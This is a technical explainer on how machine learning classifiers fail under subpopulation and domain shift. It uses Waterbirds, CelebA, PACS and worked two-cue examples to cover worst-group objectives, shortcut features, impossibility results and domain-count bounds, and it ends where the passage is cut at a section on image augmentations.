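# Robustness of machine learning predictors to subpopulation and domain shift

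## What are subpopulation shift and domain shift?

In machine learning, a predictor is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as the kind of bird in the photograph. Developers fit it to labelled examples, called the training data, and then apply it to inputs whose labels they don't know. The usual justification assumes that both sets of inputs come from the same probability distribution. In practice, the distributions often differ. For example, a hospital may change its scanner, or patients who were rare in the training records may be common at the clinic that adopts the predictor. Distribution shift is any such difference between the training data and the data the predictor is used on.

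Most of the research concerns two kinds of shift. In subpopulation shift, the same groups of examples appear in training and in use, but in different proportions. In domain shift, the data in use come from a source (such as a hospital, a camera or a style of drawing) that supplied no training data.

### Training on the average

Let $P_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution behind the training data and $P_{\text{test}}$ the distribution in use. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ gives a number that grows with the error of the prediction $f(x)$ when the true label is $y$. The quantity a developer cares about is the risk, or expected loss, in use:

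$$R_{\text{test}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{test}}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

But the developer has only $n$ examples from $P_{\text{train}}$. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model with the lowest average loss on those examples:

$$\hat f_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes ERM as the standard way to train a model, and it is the baseline that every other method in this area has to beat. ERM pools all examples and gives each one weight $1/n$, regardless of which hospital a scan came from or what background a photograph has. A group that makes up 1% of the training data therefore supplies 1% of the terms in the sum, so a model can fail on most of that group with little effect on the average. If the group still makes up 1% of the data when the model is used, these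 failures have little effect on overall performance, though they matter to the people in the group.

In-distribution accuracy is a trained model's accuracy on held-out data from $P_{\text{train}}$, and out-of-distribution accuracy is its accuracy on data from a shifted distribution. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate.

### Groups, and the Waterbirds example

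An attribute is any property of an example other than its label, such as the background of a photograph or the colour of a shape. A group is the set of examples that share the same label and attribute value, so two labels and two attribute values make four groups.

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, put together from two older collections. They cut birds out of the photographs in one collection and pasted them onto scenes from the other: ocean or lake for a water background, bamboo or broadleaf forest for a land background. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training set they gave 95% of the birds in each class the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups automatically, lists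 the resulting counts:

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

That makes 4,795 images, of which the largest group holds 73.0% and the smallest, waterbirds on land, 1.2%.

A classifier that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" over water and "landbird" over land, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images, or 95.0%. It is wrong on every landbird over water and every waterbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore 0%.

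In the test set, unlike the training set, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds (2,255 landbirds on each, 642 waterbirds on each), because at a 5% share the rare groups would have too few images for a reliable measurement. The background classifier scores 50% on these images. However, when Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they weight the four test accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set, which would raise the background classifier's score back to 95%. This average is therefore an in-distribution figure, even though the test images are balanced.

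The dataset is small and artificial, and models may well find pasted birds easier or harder to classify than birds in unedited photos. Even so, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses it, with the same four groups.

### Why the worst group stands in for every reweighting

Subpopulation shift has a compact formula. Write $P_g$ for the distribution of examples within group $g$. Training and test distributions are then two mixtures of the same ingredients:

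$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g,$$

where the weights in each sum are non-negative and add up to 1. This is the form that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give it. In Waterbirds the training weights, taking the table row by row, are 0.730, 0.038, 0.012 and 0.220, and the test weights are 0.389, 0.389, 0.111 and 0.111.

The difficulty is that nobody knows $\beta$ when training the model. A cautious developer could try to prepare for every possible $\beta$ at once, by choosing the model whose risk under the least favourable mixture is as low as possible. There are infinitely many mixtures, so this looks hopeless, but it reduces to something simple:

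$$\min_f \max_{\beta} \sum_g \beta_g R_g(f) \;=\; \min_f \max_g R_g(f),$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the model's risk on group $g$. To see why, fix a model. Its risk under any mixture is a weighted average of its group risks, and a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. The mixture that puts all its weight on the worst group reaches that largest number exactly. (Sagawa and colleagues put the same point in the language of linear programming: a linear function on the set of weights attains its maximum at a corner, and each corner is a single group.)

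Suppose a model errs on 2% of landbirds on land, 20% of landbirds over water, 40% of waterbirds on land and 5% of waterbirds over water. Its overall error is 3.8% with the training weights and 13.5% with the test weights, and no choice of weights can raise it above 40%. The model's worst-group accuracy, here 60%, is therefore a lower bound on its accuracy under any group weights, and it is calculated without the training proportions $\alpha$.

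One assumption behind the guarantee is that the groups are the right ones. If a model performs very badly on small birds but nobody recorded size as an attribute, worst-group accuracy over backgrounds will not reveal the problem. A developer could protect against a much wider family of distributions, such as all those within some distance of the training data, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that this tends to produce overly pessimistic models, fitted to implausible worst cases. Defining groups lets the developer use prior knowledge to focus on realistic shifts.

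The other assumption is that each $P_g$ stays fixed while the weights change, so that waterbirds on land look the same in use as they did in training. In *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025) state a version of this for medical data, in which patients with the same age group and disease have the same distribution of symptoms in training and in use, while the mix of ages and diseases may change. They contrast it with two older, narrower assumptions in statistics. Under covariate shift, only the distribution of the inputs changes, and the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Under label shift, only the frequencies of the labels change, and the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same.

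Neither label shift nor covariate shift describes Waterbirds well when a model relies on the background. The share of waterbirds with water behind them falls from 95% in training to 50% in the test set, whereas under label shift it would stay the same. The probability that a bird over water is a waterbird also falls, from 85% to 22%, so covariate shift doesn't hold either for a model that sees only backgrounds.

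### Domains with no training data

The worst-group argument needs examples from each group to estimate $R_g$, and under domain shift those examples are unavailable. A domain here is a source of data, such as one hospital or one camera. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection of shifts from real applications, subpopulation shift means that every test domain also occurs in training ($\mathcal{D}^{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}$) but in different proportions, while domain generalisation means that no test domain occurs in training ($\mathcal{D}^{\text{test}} \cap \mathcal{D}^{\text{train}} = \emptyset$).

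Domain generalisation is the task of learning from one or more training domains to predict well on a domain from which no data are available. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) describes the case of several training domains, $S_1, \dots, S_M$, with each $S_j$ sampled from its own distribution $P_j(X, Y)$, and a test domain that differs from all of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, state the goal as predicting well on distributions different from those seen in training.

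Generalising to an arbitrary new domain is impossible without some further assumption, because the new domain could reverse every label. *WILDS* makes the problem tractable by keeping the new domains similar to the old ones. For example, a model is trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another, where the task is the same but details such as the staining differ. *WILDS* typically scores a model by its maximum error over the test domains for subpopulation shift, and by its average error on the test distribution for domain generalisation. A model can therefore score well on an unseen hospital and still do very poorly on some kinds of patient there.

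### Four basic types of shift

"The proportions changed" can mean several things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Yang and colleagues sort the possibilities by splitting each input into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, whose relation to the label stays the same everywhere (the shape of the bird), and attributes $a$ (its background). Bayes' theorem then breaks the probability of a label into three factors:

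$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The left-hand factor measures how strongly the core features point to the label, and by assumption it doesn't shift. A shift can change the attribute factor in the middle or the label frequency $P(y)$ on the right. The attribute, here the background, influences an ideal prediction only when the core features leave some doubt about the label, as when the bird is small or half hidden. If they leave no doubt, the attribute factor equals 1.

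Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic types:

- **Spurious correlation.** An attribute goes with a label in training and not in the test data. In the Waterbirds training set a water background is 19 times as common behind a waterbird as behind a landbird, and in the test set it is equally common behind both. A model that has absorbed the training ratio will be too confident in "waterbird" whenever it meets water.
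- **Attribute imbalance.** Some attribute values are much rarer than others in training, whatever the label, and the test data restore the balance. Predictions for the rare values are less confident.
- **Class imbalance.** Some labels are much rarer than others in training, so the model leans towards the common ones. Always answering "landbird" scores 76.8% on the Waterbirds training set.
- **Attribute generalisation.** Some attribute values have probability zero in training and occur in the test data. The model has to rely on core features alone.

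Domain shift and subpopulation shift overlap in attribute generalisation. If the attribute is the hospital, then testing on a hospital with no training data is a domain shift. It is also the limiting case of a subpopulation shift in which $\alpha_g$ is zero and $\beta_g$ is not. Yang and colleagues count it as subpopulation shift, whereas the definition of subpopulation shift in *WILDS* excludes it.

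Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, had earlier proposed a scheme with three types. They treat the label as one attribute among several, and assume that a shift changes how often each combination of attributes occurs, while the way a combination produces an image stays fixed. Their running example is dSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes in three colours in which the task is to name the shape. Their names line up with those of Yang and colleagues as follows, judging by the definitions:

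| Yang and colleagues | Wiles and colleagues | In coloured dSprites, training data with... |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Spurious correlation | mostly blue ellipses and red hearts |
| Attribute imbalance | Low-data drift | only a handful of red shapes |
| Class imbalance | No separate name | only a handful of hearts |
| Attribute generalisation | Unseen data shift | no red shapes |

The fit is close but not perfect. Wiles and colleagues call unseen data shift a special case of low-data drift, and they require at least two values of the attribute in training so that a model can learn from the variation that colour is irrelevant. Their scheme has no separate entry for class imbalance, although an uneven label is formally low-data drift in the label. The names in the left-hand column are better to keep because they cover more cases.

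Real datasets mix types of subpopulation shift. Yang and colleagues list Waterbirds under spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance. They measure the strength of a spurious correlation by normalised mutual information, $2I(A;Y)/(H(A)+H(Y))$, which is 0 when attribute and label are independent and 1 when each determines the other. Using the group counts in *ExMap*, this is about 0.67 for Waterbirds but only 0.11 for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which the label is blond hair and the attribute is gender. The CelebA value is low because the correlation runs in one direction. 94% of the blond people are women, but the people without blond hair are split almost evenly between women and men. Papers routinely present the two datasets side by side as examples of spurious correlation, but a method that succeeds on one may be solving a rather different problem from that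 in the other.

Researchers also classify the same dataset differently. Liu and colleagues describe CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, as having a spurious correlation between toxicity and mentions of demographic groups. Yang and colleagues classify it under attribute imbalance and class imbalance. So a claim that a method "works for spurious correlations" depends partly on which datasets the researchers making it put in that category.

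### The datasets that recur

A few datasets carry much of the evidence on these questions.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute or domain | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background: water or land | Worst-group accuracy |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender: male or female | Worst-group accuracy |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of any of 8 demographic identities | Worst-group accuracy |
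| PACS | 7 classes, such as dog, guitar and house | Style: photo, art painting, cartoon or sketch | Accuracy on each held-out style, and their average |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour cells present or not | Hospital | Average accuracy on an unseen hospital |
| iWildCam | Which animal, if any | Location of the camera | Top-1 accuracy in Wiles and colleagues |
| dSprites | Shape: heart, ellipse or square | Colour: red, green or blue | Top-1 accuracy on a balanced test set |

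(Top-1 accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model's single best guess is right.)

Worst-group accuracy can be based on few examples. CelebA has 162,770 training images, but its smallest group, blond men, has only 1,387 training images and, by the count in *ExMap*, 180 test images. At an accuracy near 50%, an estimate from 180 images has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points from sampling, so a difference of two or three points between methods on CelebA means little without repeated runs and careful interpretation. Each waterbird group in Waterbirds has 642 test images, which reduces the standard error to about 2 points at the same accuracy.

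CivilComments departs from the mixture formula in a different way, because its groups overlap. It has 16 groups, one for each pairing of an identity with a label, and a comment that mentions both women and Muslims belongs to more than one. Worst-group accuracy is still well defined, but because of the overlap it is no longer an exact summary of all possible reweightings.

PACS comes from *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) and is named after its four styles. It has 1,670 photos, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, according to *Fuse and Attend* (2022). Experimenters train a model on three styles and test it on the fourth, repeating this for each style. The average of the four results can hide large differences between styles. In *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020), one model averaged 84.6% accuracy but reached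 96.3% on photos and 78.9% on sketches.

The same dataset can be used to test different shifts, so two papers can both report accuracy on Camelyon17 while measuring robustness to different things. *WILDS* uses Camelyon17 to test domain shift by holding out whole hospitals. Wiles and colleagues use that version too, but they also build other shifts from the same slides. For spurious correlation, they select training images so that a given hospital supplies either only slides with tumours or only slides without. For attribute imbalance, they keep just a few images from certain hospitals.

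## Why do accurate models fail on rare groups and new domains?

A model can score 95% on held-out data from its training distribution and far less on a rare group or new domain, for three different reasons. First, the model with the lowest average loss may fail on some group or domain. Second, training may produce a model that relies on a shortcut even though a reliable feature would fit the training data just as well. Third, the training data may be compatible with several rules that make different predictions on new data, in which case no method can find the right rule from the training data alone.

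### A worked example with two cues

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model sees only two cues, each also +1 or −1. The core cue agrees with the label 85% of the time in every domain. The shortcut agrees with it 95% of the time in training but at a different rate in other domains. Given the label, the two cues err independently. In a bird photograph, the core cue might be a blurry outline of the bird, and the shortcut might be the background.

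The training data then divide as follows:

| | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Core cue right | 80.75% | 4.25% |
| Core cue wrong | 14.25% | 0.75% |

The core cue and the shortcut give different predictions on 4.25 + 14.25 = 18.5% of training examples, and the shortcut is right on 14.25/18.5 = 77% of those. The most accurate predictor in training therefore always follows the shortcut and ignores the core cue. It scores 95%, compared with 85% for a predictor that follows the core cue.

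| How often the shortcut agrees with the label | Follow the shortcut | Follow the core cue |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training) | 95% | 85% |
| 50% (shortcut uninformative) | 50% | 85% |
| 5% (shortcut mostly reversed) | 5% | 85% |

These probabilities are exact, not estimated from a sample, so overfitting does not cause the failure. A developer with unlimited data from the training distribution would get the same predictor. The developer could not detect the problem from in-distribution accuracy either, because the predictor that does worse on the new domains does better on the training distribution.

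### How a good average can hide a failing domain

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives an even simpler example. On a two-class task, one model has an error rate of 0.3 on every domain. Another has an error rate of 0 on half of the domains and 0.5 on the other half. With equal amounts of data from each domain, their average error rates are 0.30 and 0.25, so ERM selects the second model, even though it does no better than random guessing on half of the domains.

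ERM can select the uneven model even when the failing domains supply most of the data. If their share is $w$, the model's average error is $0.5w$, so ERM selects it as long as $0.5w < 0.3$, or $w < 60\%$. Collecting more data in the same proportions makes ERM more likely to select it.

Dwork, Hu and Shao analyse a min-max version of ERM that removes this problem. It chooses the model with the smallest worst-case error over the training domains, so it would select the model with error 0.3 throughout. The same idea works for the two cues if the developer has recorded the shortcut as an attribute. On training examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label, the shortcut predictor has an accuracy of 0% and the core predictor 85%, so a worst-group objective selects the core cue. This lowers average training accuracy by 10 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the developer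 thinks the shortcut is to fail, and the developer can't determine that likelihood from the training data.

Group DRO minimises the risk of the worst group on a list the developer supplies, so it protects only the listed groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any division of the population into at least two groups, there is some group for which one of two things holds when it is left off the list. Either the ERM model was already optimal for the remaining groups, so Group DRO need not improve on it, or some Group DRO solution has a higher risk on the omitted group than ERM does.

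With two groups, this follows because ERM minimises $\pi_1 R_1 + \pi_2 R_2$, where $\pi_g$ is a group's share of the population and $R_g$ is the model's risk on it. Any model with a lower $R_2$ must have a higher $R_1$, or its weighted sum would be below the minimum. So training for group 2 alone either changes nothing or hurts group 1. The proposition assumes exact minimisation of the population risks, and it guarantees only that such a group exists, so many omitted groups may not be harmed.

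### Why training settles on shortcuts

In the two-cue example, following the shortcut was the most accurate policy available because the core cue was often wrong. In many real tasks, however, the core cue is reliable. For example, a careful person can tell most waterbirds from landbirds on any background, yet models trained by ERM often rely on the background.

If both cues in the example instead agreed with the label on every training example, a model could follow either the core cue or the shortcut and have zero error in training and on held-out data. A worst-group objective couldn't separate the two, because the groups in which the shortcut is wrong would be empty. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can return many models that have equally good held-out accuracy but behave differently once the data shift. Which model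 the developer gets then depends on something other than accuracy, such as the architecture, the optimiser or the network's random initialisation.

When several features predict the label, training tends to produce models that rely on the ones that are easier to compute. This tendency is called simplicity bias. For example, a network can detect a blue background from a few patches of colour, but to detect the shape of a bird's bill it must combine edges from several parts of the image. If both predict the label, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, will tend to pick up the colour early. Once the network has brought the loss close to zero using colour, there is little remaining error to push it towards using the bill.

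For linear classifiers, *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) formalizes a related argument. Each input has core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and one shortcut feature $x_{\text{sp}}$, which equals $+B$ or $-B$. The sign of the shortcut matches the label $y$ in the majority of training examples and is the opposite in the minority. The classifier computes a score $w_{\text{core}} \cdot x_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}}x_{\text{sp}}$ and predicts its sign. The margin of an example is $y$ times the score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. A maximum-margin classifier uses the weight vector with the smallest norm (length) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

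Suppose the core features are good enough to fit every training example without help. There are still two ways to reach the required margins:

- Use the core features alone. The squared norm is $\lVert v \rVert^2$, where $v$ is the shortest vector of core weights with a margin of 1 on all examples.
- Set $w_{\text{sp}} = 1/B$, which gives each majority example a margin of +1 and each minority example −1. The core weights then only have to lift the minority by 2 without lowering the majority. The squared norm is $1/B^2 + 4\lVert \tilde v \rVert^2$, where $\tilde v$ is the shortest vector of core weights with a margin of 1 on the minority and at least 0 on the majority.

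Every example that needs a margin of 1 adds a constraint, so the required norm grows with the number of such examples. The paper plots this growth for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). When the minority is small, $\tilde v$ can be much shorter than $v$, and the paper calls this gap a geometric skew. If $\lVert v \rVert^2 = 100$, $\lVert \tilde v \rVert^2 = 10$ and $B = 1$, the squared norm is 41 with the shortcut and 100 without it. The classifier then uses the shortcut even though the core features would be enough on their own. If the shortcut later flips on a majority example whose margin of 1 came entirely from the shortcut, the margin falls to −1 and the prediction is wrong.

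In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that enlarging a model well beyond the size needed for zero training error can raise test error on minority groups while lowering average error. They observed this in simulations and on two image datasets. The strength of the effect depended on the proportions of majority and minority groups and on how clean a signal the spurious feature gave. They analysed a linear model and attributed the effect to a bias towards memorising fewer examples.

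The original two-cue example shows why such a bias would matter. To reach zero training error on 1,000 examples, a model that follows the shortcut has to memorise about 50 exceptions, and one that follows the core cue has to memorise about 150. A large model can do either, but the shortcut requires less memorisation, and memorising exceptions doesn't help with new examples of the same kind. Giving the 50 exceptions more weight doesn't change how many there are to memorise, and Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that this standard remedy fails for very large models. Discarding majority examples until each side has 50 leaves 50 exceptions to the shortcut but only about 15 to the core cue. The same researchers found that discarding majority data achieved low minority error, though it wastes data.

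Bigger models are not always less robust. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trained linear classifiers on the outputs of DINOv2, a family of pretrained image models, and tested them on PACS styles that were absent from the training data. Average accuracy was 87.6% with a small version of DINOv2 and 96.1% with a large one. This is compatible with the 2020 result, because a larger pretrained model may supply better core features, and PACS accuracy doesn't measure performance on minority groups. The 2020 result is evidence only about increasing model size when the training data contain a strong shortcut.

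### Why the training data may not settle the question

The names "core" and "shortcut" rely on an outside observer's knowledge. To the learner, the cues are just two columns of numbers, one agreeing with the label 85% of the time and the other 95%. The same training data could come from a world in which the 95% cue is stable and the 85% cue fails elsewhere. In that world, the ERM predictor scores 95% everywhere and the supposedly robust alternative fails. With one training domain and no other knowledge, there is no basis for favouring either world. Data from several domains would show which cue's relation to the label is stable. Penalties on features whose relation to the label varies across domains are based on this idea, but they have rarely beaten ERM in practice.

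Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that a similar ambiguity can defeat a learner with rather more information. Domain adaptation differs from domain generalisation in that the learner gets data from the new domain. Here it receives labelled examples from a source distribution $Q$ and unlabelled examples from the target distribution $P$. Ben-David and colleagues examined three assumptions that might make this enough:

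- **Covariate shift.** The probability of each label given the input is the same under $Q$ and $P$.
- **Similar inputs.** The distance $d$ between the two input distributions is small. It is measured only on sets of inputs where two models from the chosen class disagree.
- **A shared good model.** Some model in the class has low error on both distributions, so that $\lambda = \min_h [R_Q(h) + R_P(h)]$ is small.

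Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared good model suffice together, even for plain ERM on the source data, because every model in the class satisfies

$$|R_P(h) - R_Q(h)| \le \lambda + d.$$

If covariate shift replaces either assumption, the impossibility theorems show that every learning algorithm can fail. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a pair of distributions on which the algorithm has a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

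One construction shows what can go wrong when no single model fits both domains. It places points at equal, tiny intervals along a line. The odd-numbered points are source inputs, all labelled 0, and the even-numbered points are target inputs. A threshold classifier, which cuts the line at one place, can barely distinguish the two input distributions. Covariate shift requires that any input have the same label distribution in both domains, which holds trivially here because the domains share no points. But the target labels could be all 0 or all 1, and the learner receives the same data in both cases. Whatever it predicts, its target error rates under the two labellings add to 1, so it errs on at least half of the target in one of them.

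The same problem applies to photographs. Two photographs are almost never identical, so assuming that identical inputs have identical label probabilities links almost no training image to a test image. Predicting test labels from training images therefore requires a further assumption about which inputs count as similar.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting the source data to resemble the target can increase target error. Suppose source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The threshold classifier with the lowest source error predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it. Reweighting the source towards inputs above 0.9 makes the classifier predict 1 there, which corrects every target prediction if the target labels are 1 but makes every one wrong if they are 0. A learner with only unlabelled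 target inputs can't tell which case applies.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) showed that even under very strong assumptions, the total sample needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of that sample can consist of unlabelled target inputs, which are usually much cheaper than labels, and the labelled source sample can stay at its ordinary size.

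### How many domains are enough?

Domain generalisation allows no target data of any kind, so the learner has to rely on the variety of its training domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao ask how many training domains it needs. They assume that training domains and future domains are random draws from the same distribution over domains, and that some model in the class has an error at least $\alpha$ below a threshold $\tau$ on all of them. They make no assumption about how the domains resemble one another.

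Their answer depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension, $D$, which is the size of the largest set of domains that the class of models shatters. The class shatters a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two parts, some model in the class has error below $\tau - \alpha$ on each domain in one part and above $\tau$ on each domain in the other. For example, it shatters a set of two hospitals if it includes a model that works at both, one that works at neither, and, for each hospital, one that works only there. Knowing that a model works at one hospital then doesn't tell us whether it works at the other.

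With $n$ training domains and enough data from each, min-max ERM returns, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a model whose error exceeds $\tau$ on at most a share

$$O\!\left(\frac{D \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

of future domains. A lower bound has the same form without the $\log^2 n$ factor, although it applies to a slightly stricter threshold and may require adding a few artificial domains to the family. The number that matters is the number of domains. A million images from three hospitals are still only three draws.

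Dwork, Hu and Shao also relate $D$ to the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of a class of models as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. $D$ is at most of the order of the VC dimension times $\log(1/\alpha)$ and can be far smaller. For example, it is 1 if all the domains are alike. So any class that can be trained to generalise within a single distribution can also be trained to generalise across domains, given enough of them. However, $D$ is generally hard to compute, and an experiment with three training styles, such as those on PACS, has far too few domains for the bound to guarantee much.

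The assumption that training and target domains are drawn at random from the same pool can also fail, as when a developer trains a model on large research hospitals and deploys it in rural clinics. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops this assumption and lets an adversary choose both the training domains and the target. No absolute guarantee is then possible, because the target may have nothing in common with the training domains.

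They propose a relative guarantee instead. The learner must do nearly as well on the target domain as the worst of the models in the class whose error is at most $\beta$ on all $k$ training domains. The only assumption is that at least one model in the class has error at most $\alpha$ on every training domain, for some $\alpha < \beta$.

For the two cues, suppose the class contains only the shortcut rule and the core rule, with $\beta = 20\%$. Both survive training on the original domain, with errors of 5% and 15%. On a target where the shortcut is mostly reversed, the worse of the two, the shortcut rule, has an error of 95%, so the guarantee is worthless. Adding a training domain where the shortcut is uninformative eliminates the shortcut rule, because its error there is 50%. Only the core rule remains, and its error is 15% on every target in the example.

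In the worst case, the number of labelled examples needed to find a survivor across $k$ training domains grows in proportion to $k$ times the VC dimension. If the developer tolerates models that fail on a small fraction $\gamma$ of training domains, $1/\gamma$ replaces $k$. With $\gamma = 1\%$, this cuts the requirement tenfold for 1,000 domains but doesn't reduce it for 100. However, the set of survivors may grow, and its worst member may perform worse on the target. A labelled sample from the target doesn't reduce the worst-case requirement until it is about large enough to train a model on its own.

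### When the right answer changes with the domain

The results on the number of domains all assume that a single model does reasonably well on every training domain. This assumption can fail under posterior drift, where the relation between input and label changes across domains, so the best model for one domain may be wrong for another. Posterior drift is common in language data. Zhu and colleagues cite a sentence about old people's faces that two out of five annotators rated very positive, two rated somewhat positive and one rated very negative. If each annotator is treated as a domain, no single label is right for all of them.

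Zhu and colleagues compare ERM on pooled data, which predicts from the input $x$ alone, with a version that also receives metadata $m$ about the domain, such as an annotator's age. Two quantities describe the drift. For every input and every value of the metadata, the most likely label leads the runner-up by a probability of at least $\gamma$. And if one draws two values of the metadata at random for the same input, the best labels differ with probability at least $\epsilon$. The best possible pooled model then has an error rate at least

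$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}$$

higher than the best possible model with metadata. The proof is short. When two domains require different labels for the same input, a pooled model gives one answer and must be wrong for at least one of them. It therefore departs from the best informed answer with probability at least $\epsilon/2$, and each departure costs at least $\gamma$.

In the two-cue example, suppose the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time in half of the domains and 5% of the time in the other half. The shortcut is uninformative in the pooled data, so the best pooled model follows the core cue and scores 85%. A model that is told which kind of domain it is in can follow the shortcut in one half and reverse it in the other, scoring 95% in both. Here $\gamma$ is 0.54 and $\epsilon$ is 0.30, so the theorem guarantees a gain of about 8 points, and the true gain is 10. Unlabelled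 inputs are enough to identify the kind of domain, because the two cues agree with each other 81.5% of the time in one kind and 18.5% in the other. Ignoring the shortcut was the safe choice when the domain was unknown, but it is no longer the best choice once the domain can be identified.

If one classifier is the best for every domain, metadata can't lower the best achievable error. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is the case for the usual image benchmarks and helps to explain why pooled ERM is so hard to beat on them. Their experiments broadly fit the theory:

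| Task | Metadata | Pooled ERM | ERM with metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, many annotators | Annotator's demographic profile | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Amazon review ratings, unseen reviewers | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| PACS, small DINOv2 model | Name of the style | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| PACS, large DINOv2 model | Name of the style | 96.1% | 96.3% |

The sentiment result is large enough to call for some caution, because age and region seem unlikely to predict a person's ratings that well unless the profiles are detailed enough to identify individual annotators. The gain on Amazon reviews is more believable as a typical effect, but at 1.2 points it is barely larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty that Zhu and colleagues report for the pooled model.

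### What data, objectives and prior knowledge can fix

| Problem | More data from the same domains | Data from new domains | Worst-case objective | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average hides a failure | No help | Helps if it changes the average enough | Removes it for listed groups | Needed to list the groups |
| Training settles on a shortcut | Helps only if it adds examples where the cues conflict | Helps if the shortcut fails there | No help if no examples conflict | Can rule out the shortcut |
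| Training data don't settle the answer | No help | Helps if future domains resemble them | No help on its own | Necessary in some form |
| The right answer varies by domain | No help to a pooled model | No help to a pooled model | Yields a compromise at best | Helps if metadata identify the domain |

Data from a new domain can help far more than extra data from an old one. In the original two-cue example, ERM switches to the core cue once the shortcut's agreement rate in the pooled training data falls below 85%. If a share $p$ of the data comes from a domain where the shortcut is uninformative, that rate is $0.95(1-p) + 0.5p$, which drops below 85% when $p$ exceeds about 22%. With 10,000 examples from the original domain, this takes roughly 2,900 from the new one, and adding a million more from the original would only increase the number needed.

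Such a domain is often unavailable. But a developer who knows that the background doesn't determine a bird's species can create the missing conflicts by altering the training images, for example by pasting the same bird onto a different background.

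## How do general-purpose perturbations of the training data work?

Developers often don't know how the data will change. They can still alter the training images in generic ways, such as cropping, recolouring or blending them, and hope that a model that copes with these alterations will also cope with the real shift. A more specific alteration, such as pasting a bird onto a different background, only makes sense if the developer expects backgrounds to change.

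Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, describe such methods with an older principle called vicinal risk minimisation. It replaces each training example $(x_i, y_i)$ with a neighbourhood of altered examples $(\tilde x, \tilde y)$, drawn from a distribution $\nu_i$ that the developer chooses, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{(\tilde x, \tilde y)\sim \nu_i}\big[\ell(f(\tilde x), \tilde y)\big].$$

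If $\nu_i$ returns only the original example, this is ERM. In practice, the training program draws a new alteration each time it feeds an image to the network, so 90 passes over the data produce up to 90 versions of each image.

When all altered versions of a training image keep its original label, the model must make the same prediction for each of them to reach a low loss. This makes it invariant to the alteration, at least around the training images. When the alterations are small steps in many directions, the prediction has to change slowly around each image, so the model becomes smoother. Either property helps under a shift if the new domain differs from the old one in roughly the way the altered images differ from the originals.

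Most of these methods don't change how labels and attributes are paired. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, 95% of waterbirds appear against water, and flipping the images or adding slight noise doesn't change that. The background remains as predictive a shortcut as before, unless the perturbation happens to hide it more often than it hides the bird.

### Crops, flips and colour jitter

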